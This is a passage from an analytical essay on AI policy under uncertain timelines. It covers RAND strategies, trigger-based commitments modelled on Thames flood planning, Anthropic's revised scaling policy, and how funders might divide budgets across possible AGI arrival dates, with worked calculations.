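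They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons quickly. The aim is to leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible in a world with advanced AI. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique on a blog, lists more specific measures:

- stronger protection for AI infrastructure and key staff, with backup systems and facilities spread over more sites;
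- a Strategic AI Response Agency, to speed up work on countermeasures;
- a National Intelligence Center for AI, to monitor rivals' AI development and spot emerging military threats.

A rival strategy, known as MAIM, relies on countries threatening to disable each other's AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND researcher argues that such threats are not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. An option theorist would have a similar objection, since an attack would be almost impossible to undo and would be based on poor information.

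The critique's most serious objection to Rideout is that if AI can rapidly improve itself, a country that tries to ride out the transition could fall permanently behind, however well it protects its data centres. It would have paid to keep options open that it then had no time to use. How much this matters depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. Suppose the measures cost 1, and save 4 if the transition is slow but nothing if it is fast. They are worth buying if the chance of a slow transition is above 25%. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development makes Rideout less attractive, but a government would have to be fairly sure of a fast takeoff to reject it for that reason alone.

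Another objection in the critique is that Rideout's approach to intelligence is contradictory. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that one country can reliably tell when another is close to AGI, yet they want a new agency to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to respond. The objection has some merit, because AI work can be secret and spread across many companies. But a military system has to be tested and deployed outside the laboratory, so it should be easier to notice than a new ability inside a data centre.

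The doubts about cost and about how China would react are harder to dismiss. Frelinger and Mueller call the strategy relatively cheap, but spreading out data centres and duplicating equipment would take money and engineers away from AI development. New agencies might also slow decisions down. Chinese leaders could mistake the protective measures for preparations for a conflict, which would increase the danger that Rideout is supposed to reduce.

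In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become common, so investing in resilience would be worthwhile even without an attack. A country that adopted advanced AI later but handled accidents better could eventually overtake the leader. Suppose the leader gains 60 units a year after losses from accidents, while a more resilient country starts two years later and gains 70. The second country catches up 12 years after it starts. Resilience is therefore a good investment if the competition lasts for decades, but not if the leader can use those first two years to shut everyone else out.

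In September 2026 RAND published a strategy called Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now to preserve options. The United States would invest in AI safety, modernise its security agencies, help people and businesses adapt, and build tools for monitoring AI and verifying international agreements. These investments would prepare the country to choose later among seven strategies, including dominating AI development, developing AI jointly with China, and negotiating a global halt that each country can verify.

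The choice would depend on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's AI programme. A change in AI timelines would therefore not settle the choice by itself. Tools for checking what other countries are doing look especially valuable, because both joint development and a global halt would need them.

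Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stresses that all this would be expensive, and compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Even with enough money, not every option can stay open for long, because trying one strategy can rule out another. If the United States tried to dominate AI and suppress its rivals first, China would probably be much less willing to join a shared project later.

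## Plans tied to observed events instead of dates

A government that has prepared a way to slow AI research still has to decide when to use it. It could commit to a specific response once AI gains a particular capability. Planners call such an event a trigger if they choose it in advance, can observe it, and have said what they will change when it happens. With a trigger, the government acts sooner if AI improves quickly and waits if progress stalls. If it picked a year instead, such as 2030, it would have to reconsider whenever forecasts changed.

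Flood planners have worked this way since the 2000s, and AI companies began to do so in 2023.

### Flood defences for an unknown sea level

The Thames Barrier protects London from tidal floods, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Germany's development agency puts the lead time for a major change to the defences at 20 to 30 years (GIZ, 2024). Engineers will be decades late if they wait until the barrier is nearly too low, but replacing it now risks building the wrong thing.

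England's Environment Agency therefore monitors the Thames estuary and delays the choice. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes a ten-year review of ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, and people and property on the floodplain. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets a deadline of 2040 for deciding what to do about the Thames Barrier and 2070 for having the solution in place, though monitoring could change either date. Neither has changed so far. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that sea levels are rising at the rates the original plan anticipated, so the 2070 date stands.

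The Thames Estuary planners have changed their estimate of how long planning takes more than their estimate of sea levels. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* raises the time needed to plan higher defences downstream of the barrier from five years to between 10 and 15. The defences are still due by 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 at the latest, instead of 2035, a change that monitoring water levels alone would not have revealed.

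*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops a general method for such plans and tries it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. In this method, an action reaches a tipping point when it no longer meets its goals. The date when that happens, called the action's sell-by date, depends on how the future unfolds. Planners map which actions could follow each tipping point, then choose signposts to monitor and the values that will trigger a change.

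In the Dutch example, the current way of managing a large freshwater lake would probably work for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about ten. The government would need a bigger change only after that, such as raising the lake or moving farmers to crops that tolerate salt. Planners need only a rough estimate for this, such as that a tipping point will come in about 50 years and no sooner than 40. However, the example is a simplified test, and the results of a real plan would take decades to appear.

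Planners choosing what to monitor have to weigh early warning against persuasiveness. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) explain that global sea level gives an earlier and clearer signal than the level along the Dutch coast. Flood damage may convince officials more, but it comes later and has many causes. AI planners face the same choice between test scores, which rise early but may not persuade anyone, and accidents, which persuade people only after harm has occurred.

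### If-then commitments at AI companies

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy built on what it called if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would add stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Xavier proposes the same approach for public bodies, which would automatically tighten access, order an independent review or suspend a system once certain abilities or incidents appeared.

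Anthropic acted on one of these commitments in May 2025 by turning on its third level of protection, which includes software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company found the protections feasible and says their cost was reasonable. This is good evidence that a trigger can change what a company does when the response is affordable and mostly ready.

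### When a trigger leaves enough time

A trigger is useful only if

time from trigger to danger > lead time of the response + delay in measuring

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a study of the Thames, includes a diagram that shows how to work backwards to the latest safe moment to decide. The planner starts from the water level at which London needs new defences, then goes back by the lead time and a further margin for uncertainty.

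Suppose legislators want a law in force before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Getting the law into force takes 18 months, and testers need three months to confirm what AI can do, so the trigger has to come 21 months before AI reaches that level. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, slightly slower than METR's latest estimate, it will double 5.25 times in 21 months, growing by a factor of about 38. The trigger must therefore be set at 2,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 53 hours. A trigger at 1,000 hours, half the threshold, would leave only four months.

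Real laws can take much longer. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, note that the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and that it won approval only in March 2024. Its provisions were due to take effect six to 36 months later, so the lead time was at least 41 months. The table shows where the trigger has to be for each response, assuming the same danger level and measuring delay.

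| Response | Lead time | Trigger if task length doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring outside testers | 3 months | 1,100 hours | 710 hours |
| A fairly quick law | 18 months | 250 hours | 53 hours |
| A law as slow as the AI Act | 41 months | 26 hours | 1 hour |

With the best public models already at 27 hours, a legislature as slow as the EU's would be late at either speed.

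Unlike flood planners, who cannot stop the sea from rising, an AI company can escape the condition if it is willing to pause training when a model reaches the trigger. Pausing gives it as much time as its safeguards need, at least for its own models.

### RAND's advice on strategy

Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting for RAND gives the fullest account of how a government might use triggers. It begins with the common argument that preparing too late for AGI is worse than preparing too early. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe and everyone will see who failed. If it comes in 2050, the government will have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff that it can use anyway.

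They also take the opposing case seriously. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage research. These losses are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear, and nobody will know what research was missed. The argument that a small chance of catastrophe justifies any precaution, however expensive, would also justify unlimited spending.

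Their answer is to separate policies by how much they depend on timelines. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of AI progress and forums for international talks are worth paying for at any date. Strict safety requirements now make sense only if AGI is near, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it is far away. Officials should say openly which assumption such a policy rests on and decide what evidence would make them reconsider. The evidence differs by area:

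| Area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Abilities that a model has shown in tests before release | A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing and talent | Nothing; support should be steady | These investments take years to pay off, so stopping and starting is costly |
| Jobs and training | Measured job losses, wages and productivity | Officials can adjust their response as the effects appear, if disruption takes years |

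The jobs policy must also meet the lead-time condition. Sarma and colleagues warn that better unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislation and administrative work, so governments must build them before the job losses begin. Officials can still wait for evidence before spending money through these programs.

One proposal has two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far away: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither is meant to set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When a milestone arrives, people argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

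This caution is reasonable, but it slows the response. A government that spends six months reassessing its plans after a trigger adds six months to its lead time. In the example of the 18-month law, the trigger would then have to be set at about 19 hours instead of 53.

For continuing assessment they recommend watching five things:

- performance on reasoning problems unlike anything in a model's training data;
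- the share of AI research that AI does;
- productivity across the economy and how deeply businesses use AI;
- the size of investments in computing power, and whether more computing still brings better models;
- abilities that matter for national security, such as cyberattacks and biology.

Sarma and colleagues consider yearly reviews too slow if AGI could arrive in the late 2020s. When AI abilities double every four months, a year-old finding understates them by a factor of eight. They want officials to follow several imperfect measures in real time, as financial traders do. AI companies hold the most useful data, such as how many experiments AI agents run, so Sarma and colleagues ask the companies to record it in a standard form that they could share later. They accept that much of this would come too late on the shortest credible timelines.

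### Which triggers AI has reached

Whether AI has reached the software trigger depends on how often it has to succeed. If it must succeed half the time, it would reach the trigger in about six months, around May 2027, when the 50% time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 80 (two working weeks) at the current rate. But Sarma and colleagues ask only that AI "demonstrate the capacity". AI has probably met that looser standard already, because a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks will probably finish some 80-hour projects.

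AI may also have reached the research trigger, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it. The forecasters' November estimate was that AI was multiplying the pace of progress at Anthropic by about 1.7. If the work AI takes over takes no time and people do the rest at their old speed, AI has taken over 1 − 1/1.7, or about 41%, of the work. The true share is probably higher, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers cannot multiply so easily. Sarma and colleagues don't say whether to measure the share in hours, tasks or lines of code, and it could be above half on one measure and below half on another.

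It is just as hard to tell whether Anthropic's own trigger for automated research has been met. The February version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets this trigger at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is too imprecise to show whether that has happened, and it compares the present with a more recent period than 2018–2024.

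The other indicators are mixed. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues wrote that the best models were well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September AI had scored 94%. Large effects on employment and GDP had not yet appeared. Officials following the area-by-area advice would therefore have reason to tighten security now, but not yet to expand help for displaced workers.

### Worn-out tests and false alarms

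A trigger based on a test fails when the test becomes too easy. MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when the best model scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the 90% that human experts score. Later models clustered just above that, so a planner could learn almost nothing more from the test. Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test.

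Thresholds based on training compute can also go out of date. Under the AI Act, general-purpose models face extra rules if their training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Reuel and Undheim warn that better methods might produce equally capable models with less compute, and that companies may train models to just below the threshold. They suggest that such laws specify what would prompt a review of the threshold.

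Some tests take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic supported one such test, a laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with biological work. Quick tests no longer show how risky the models are, because the models pass most of them. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", in which it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

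Frequent testing reduces the delay but produces more false alarms. Suppose a monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that AI has reached the trigger. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If officials act only after two positive results in a row, the chance falls to about 5%, but the delay grows by a month. This works if the errors are random, but not if the test is badly designed and gives the same wrong answer every month.

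Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. A sensible compromise is to take a small step after a weak signal and save the major response for a strong one. When signs appeared that the sea might rise faster than planned, the Dutch government ordered more research and kept its building schedule. In 2024 Anthropic similarly changed its threshold for models that can survive and copy themselves without human help, so that reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically bringing in stricter protections.

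### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

A company can also change its commitment before the triggering event happens. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

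Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. Others would carry on, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

It still promises to delay in two situations involving very capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, when pausing would be hardest and the danger is probably greatest.

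Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also reports on its models' risks every three to six months, sometimes with outside reviewers. These measures give outsiders more information but don't oblige the company to stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. One commenter in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies doing the same. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said that the policy would change, and Mengesha notes that it had already allowed itself to lower its protections if another developer passed a threshold without them. But that exception is much narrower than dropping the commitment.

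Revising a trigger can be sensible. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the self-copying abilities it had described were not dangerous enough to need stricter protections. The 2026 change had less to do with danger than with the disadvantage of keeping the promise if others did not make the same one. A planner should trust a company's trigger less when the response would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, so anyone relying on it has to keep checking which version applies.

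The lead-time condition helps explain what went wrong. Anthropic says it knew in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. It hoped that governments would recognize the danger and help by the time its models required that protection, but they moved slowly. Although the policy contained no dates, it depended on a guess that governments would act in time. By dropping the pause, Anthropic has also given up its means of waiting for governments to act.

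### The forecasts a trigger still needs

A trigger makes some forecasting errors harmless. If forecasters are three years wrong about when AI will reach 53 hours, the legislators are unaffected, because they start work when AI reaches that level. They still need to know how quickly AI will get from 53 hours to 2,000. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 19 months, so a law that takes 21 months would be two months late. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, the law would be more than ten months late.

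Legislators who also wanted to allow for the possible 2.3-fold error in METR's time horizons would set the trigger at 23 hours instead of 53, and AI has already passed 23 hours.

They could protect themselves better by shortening the lead time. If they drafted and debated the bill in advance, so that passing it and putting it into force took only six months, they would need nine months' warning instead of 21. A trigger at 88 hours would then be early enough even if AI's abilities doubled every two months.

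But the legislators would have to finish the draft before AI reached 88 hours, so they need to estimate when that will happen. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, AI would reach 88 in about seven months if the number of hours doubled every four months, or in about three and a half if it doubled every two.

Some work takes too long to wait for any trigger. Even if the length of tasks AI can do doubled only every seven months, a ten-year training programme that had to finish before AI could do 2,000-hour tasks would have had to start when AI could do tasks of about 37 seconds. The funder has to decide on that programme from a forecast, and can use triggers only to change it later, for example by moving money from new doctorates to one-year fellowships.

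## Spreading work across early and late dates

One student cannot both start a six-year doctorate and lobby legislators in California in 2027, but two students can split the work. Similarly, a funder with enough money can pay for a portfolio of projects, including model tests that matter if AI arrives in 2028 and a training programme that matters if it arrives in 2045. When the forecast changes, the funder should be able to move some of the money and leave most projects alone.

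### Dividing a budget

How much work should go toward each date depends on the date's probability and on leverage, which is how much good a given amount of work does if AI arrives then. A date with a 10% chance should get as much work as one with a 30% chance if it has three times the leverage.

Returns also diminish, because a funder pays for the best projects first. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a date adds the same amount of good. If pₜ is the probability of arrival at date t, Lₜ is the leverage and xₜ is the spending, the funder wants to make

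Σ pₜLₜ ln xₜ

as large as possible within a budget B. The last dollar spent on a date adds pₜLₜ/xₜ. If that figure were higher for one date than for another, the funder could gain by moving a dollar, so the best division makes it equal for all of them:

xₜ = B × pₜLₜ ÷ (the sum of pL over all dates)

Suppose the funder has $90 million, assigns probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% to arrival in 2028, 2035 and 2045, and judges the leverage for those dates to be 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its leverage gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so a proportional split is $30 million, $40 million and $20 million. Splitting by probability alone would have given 2028 only $18 million.

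The formula works for a whole budget but can mislead individuals. If every researcher did this calculation alone and chose the date with the largest product, they would all work on 2035 and nobody would prepare for 2028. People who can work on only one date need to know which dates others are working on.

### Ord's case for a broad spread

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a wide forecast. Informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally capable people have little chance of seeing the matter more clearly, even though the chance between two equals is one half.

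Individual experts' forecasts also span a wide range of dates. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped substantially, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner. His own 80% range runs from three to 100 years.

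Disagreement is a good reason for a wide forecast only if the people who disagree are about equally reliable. Todd's scoring casts some doubt on whether they are. Superforecasters, who tend to expect AGI late, did worst, while someone who took AI company leaders' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done pretty well. This is a reason to give early forecasts more weight, but it doesn't rule out late dates, because someone who correctly predicts 18 months of progress can still be wrong about when AI will transform the world.

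Ord concludes that planners should put more work into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He also thinks they should keep funding slow work, because some of it compounds. For example, in 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

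Ord's book has a one in five chance of coming out too late, but writing it could still be better than doing quicker work. Suppose the book would do 10 units of good if it came out in time and none if it came out too late, and that the author could do 6 units through quick research instead. The book's expected value is then 8 units, and it would remain the better choice until the chance of being too late reached 40%.

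Ord adds that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. If neglect raised the value of the quick research by half, from 6 to 9, the author should choose the research over the book, even though the book would probably come out in time.

### Whether early dates have more leverage

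Two common reasons for favouring early dates are that they are neglected and that an AI takeover is more likely if AI arrives soon, so there is more risk to remove. Forethought's January note on leverage accepts both points but argues that they leave out a lot.

If AI comes later, people working on safety will have more time to learn and build up resources. The effective altruism movement, which has supported much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times larger after eight years. But the extra resources might do less good per person, since governments and other donors will also have had time to act. The safety community may also have less influence by then, because many of its members now work at or with the leading AI companies and would find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project or in China.

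The note separates two ways of doing good:

- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
- trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × probability of no takeover

Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves would be a good one. Work to improve the future, such as preventing a coup carried out with AI, is wasted if AI takes over anyway. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% on an early date and 90% on a late one, the same improvement would be worth 50% more on the late date.

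Forethought concludes that work to prevent takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, while work to improve the quality of the future probably has the most if AI takes ten years or more. This conclusion is based partly on an estimate that the future, assuming no takeover, is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027.

Forethought researchers Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill produced that range by each guessing four probabilities for each date and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on good outcomes in the rows above it.

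| Chance of avoiding or achieving | Taylor (2027, 2035, 2045) | MacAskill (2027, 2035, 2045) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
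| Avoiding serious failures to think those values through or to trade with people who hold others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

The 2035 product is 29% higher than the 2027 one with Taylor's figures and 54% higher with MacAskill's. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so Taylor's 2035 product should be about 75% higher than the 2045 one, not 93% as published. The correction does not change the ranking of the dates.

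The agreement between the two columns is weak evidence because Taylor and MacAskill are colleagues who discussed the question together. Their estimates of how good the future is likely to be also differ nearly fivefold. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the last row. If each had given that row the same probability for both dates, the gap would shrink to about 19% for Taylor and 30% for MacAskill. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines higher. A planner should not use the 30% to 50% in a formula as if it were a measurement.

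By this estimate, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came in 2027 for the early work to have more leverage. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would achieve this.

Funders probably would not focus on early dates, because on short timelines the field lacks people more than money. On longer timelines, funders may be able to pay for AI systems that do research and that people can still control. MacAskill and Taylor returned to the idea of buying AI labour in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). A community could therefore reasonably aim most of its experienced staff at early dates and much of its money at later ones.

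### Whether the safety community already bets on early arrival

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for AI arriving early. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety do too much. He says they hedge strongly against early arrival and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it, though he isn't sure because it is hard to know everything the community is working on.

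Even full accounts might not show when a funder expects AI to arrive. In the example, a funder who gave 2028, 2035 and 2045 probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and thought 2028 had a leverage of 3, would spend 72% of the budget on 2028. A funder who kept the original 20% probability for 2028 but thought its leverage was 12 would spend 67% on it. Their spending would look almost the same, even though only the first funder thinks AI is likely to arrive that early.

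Some readers of Ord's essay replied that most people should focus on short timelines. They argued that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that urgent work usually remains useful if AI comes later. Others doubted that the community hedges well. They thought it does too much research that nobody could finish if AI came early, and does too little to gain time.

The available data do not show who is right. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources and lists them by funder and recipient. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts the projects offered by four training programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by research theme. Projects on the same theme can suit different dates, since one interpretability project might help companies check next year's models and another might take a decade. Herd and cousin_it (2026),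 in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, say that substantial money and effort go to both aims, but this does not show how the work is divided between early and late dates either.

Some testimony suggests that slow work struggles for support. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research. A commenter, Buck, replied that one ambitious programme, trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. Ambitious work is often slow, so Braun's complaint fits Ord's suspicion, but Buck's reply suggests that a project can be neglected for good reason.

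After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, the most prominent complaint was that people were not moving fast enough. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gave a median arrival date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and said that most nontechnical people in AI safety were not following plans likely to work within six to 12 months. Jurkovic wants them to press AI companies to slow down or pause, to seek a law or executive order in California, or, if a much worse AI incident occurs, to lobby the federal government. Under this proposal, some technical researchers would keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

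Ord worries that the community does too little work that takes five years or more, and Jurkovic worries that it does too little that takes a year or less. Both could be right if most people are on projects lasting two to four years.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes there is time until after 2027, or if it would fail with no fallback should the crucial events come later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, lower than Lifland and colleagues do, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. This is advice and does not show how many people or grants have actually moved.

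A campaign to slow AI down differs from most other work in a portfolio because it can change when advanced AI arrives. If it succeeds, arrival becomes less likely in 2028 and more likely in 2035 or 2045, which raises the value of work aimed at those later dates. A community that gave up its long-term research to campaign for a pause might win the extra time but have little research ready to continue with.

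### How the shares respond to a revision

The table shows how the $90 million should be divided under the original forecast and two possible revisions, with the same leverage as before.

| Forecast (2028, 2035, 2045) | For 2028 | For 2035 | For 2045 | Moved from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 20%, 40%, 40% | $30m | $40m | $20m | none |
| Modest revision: 30%, 40%, 30% | $40.5m | $36m | $13.5m | 12% |
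| Large revision: 60%, 30%, 10% | $64.8m | $21.6m | $3.6m | 39% |

Suppose all the money is in three-year grants, a third of which end each year. After the modest revision, the funder has to take $4 million from work for 2035 and $6.5 million from work for 2045. About $13 million of the 2035 grants and just under $7 million of the 2045 grants are ending, so the funder can make both cuts without stopping any project halfway.

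The funder could also leave the grants unchanged. Under the assumed returns, ignoring the modest revision does as much harm as losing about 3% of the budget, so the funder should ignore it if reorganising would use up more than that. Ignoring the large revision does as much harm as losing 29%.

Very small revisions hardly affect a funder with a portfolio. A shift of two percentage points made the funder who followed the median drop Late for Early, but the same shift would lead a funder with a portfolio to move $1.6 million out of $90 million.

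The large revision is harder to absorb because it calls for moving about $35 million, and only $20 million of the grants for later dates end in the first year. The funder must either cancel some of the remaining grants or wait for them to end, and waiting is dangerous when 2028 has become the most likely date. Spreading the work reduces the number of projects abandoned after a large revision, but some would still be abandoned.

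### Where spreading fails

A small funder may have too little money to split across dates. Someone with $3 million would give the three dates $1 million, $1.3 million and $0.7 million. If every useful project costs at least $2 million, none of those amounts would fund one. This funder should pick one date, preferably one that larger funders have neglected, or pool money with others.

Large funders have the same problem when a project has a minimum size. After the large revision, work for 2045 gets $3.6 million. If a university programme needs $10 million to run, the funder has to either keep spending more on it than the formula allots or close it, and may not be able to reopen it when the forecast moves back. The formula doesn't help with that choice, because it assumes that any amount of money is useful.

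A spread can also collapse if everyone changes their mind together. Imagine 100 researchers divided in the same proportions as the original budget, with 33 of them working on 2028. After the modest revision, 45 should be working on 2028, so 12 people need to move. 2028 now has the largest product of probability and leverage, at 0.9 compared with 0.8 for 2035 and 0.3 for 2045. If each of the other 67 researchers looks for the best single date and ignores what colleagues are doing, all 67 will move. If each instead moved with a probability of one in six, about 11 would move, which is close to the number needed. It would be better still for the people who could switch most easily to go first and tell the others.

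Something like this could have happened in November, when Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts earlier at the same time after METR's report, and many other people revised theirs too. Jurkovic's median had moved later, to the end of 2029, in a February note on *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. If the whole community had followed that median, it would have left its urgent work in the spring and rushed back in the autumn.

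Funding creates a similar problem, because many AI safety donors hold much of their wealth in shares of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two companies listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher.

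A crash in AI shares would probably come with slower AI progress, so the budget would shrink just as late-date work became more important. Suppose the funder holds 80% of the $90 million in AI shares, which then fall by 80%. That leaves about $32 million. If the forecast also moves to 5%, 35% and 60%, work for 2045 should get 41% of the budget instead of 22%, but its funding would still fall from $20 million to $13 million.

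Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter, since funding would be worth much less in such a world. Forethought's view of leverage implies the opposite, at least for preventing takeover, because it expects money to do more good around 2035 than in 2027. If so, AI shares would make donors richest when they have the least time to spend the money well. A donor who agrees should sell some shares now and set the proceeds aside for slow work.
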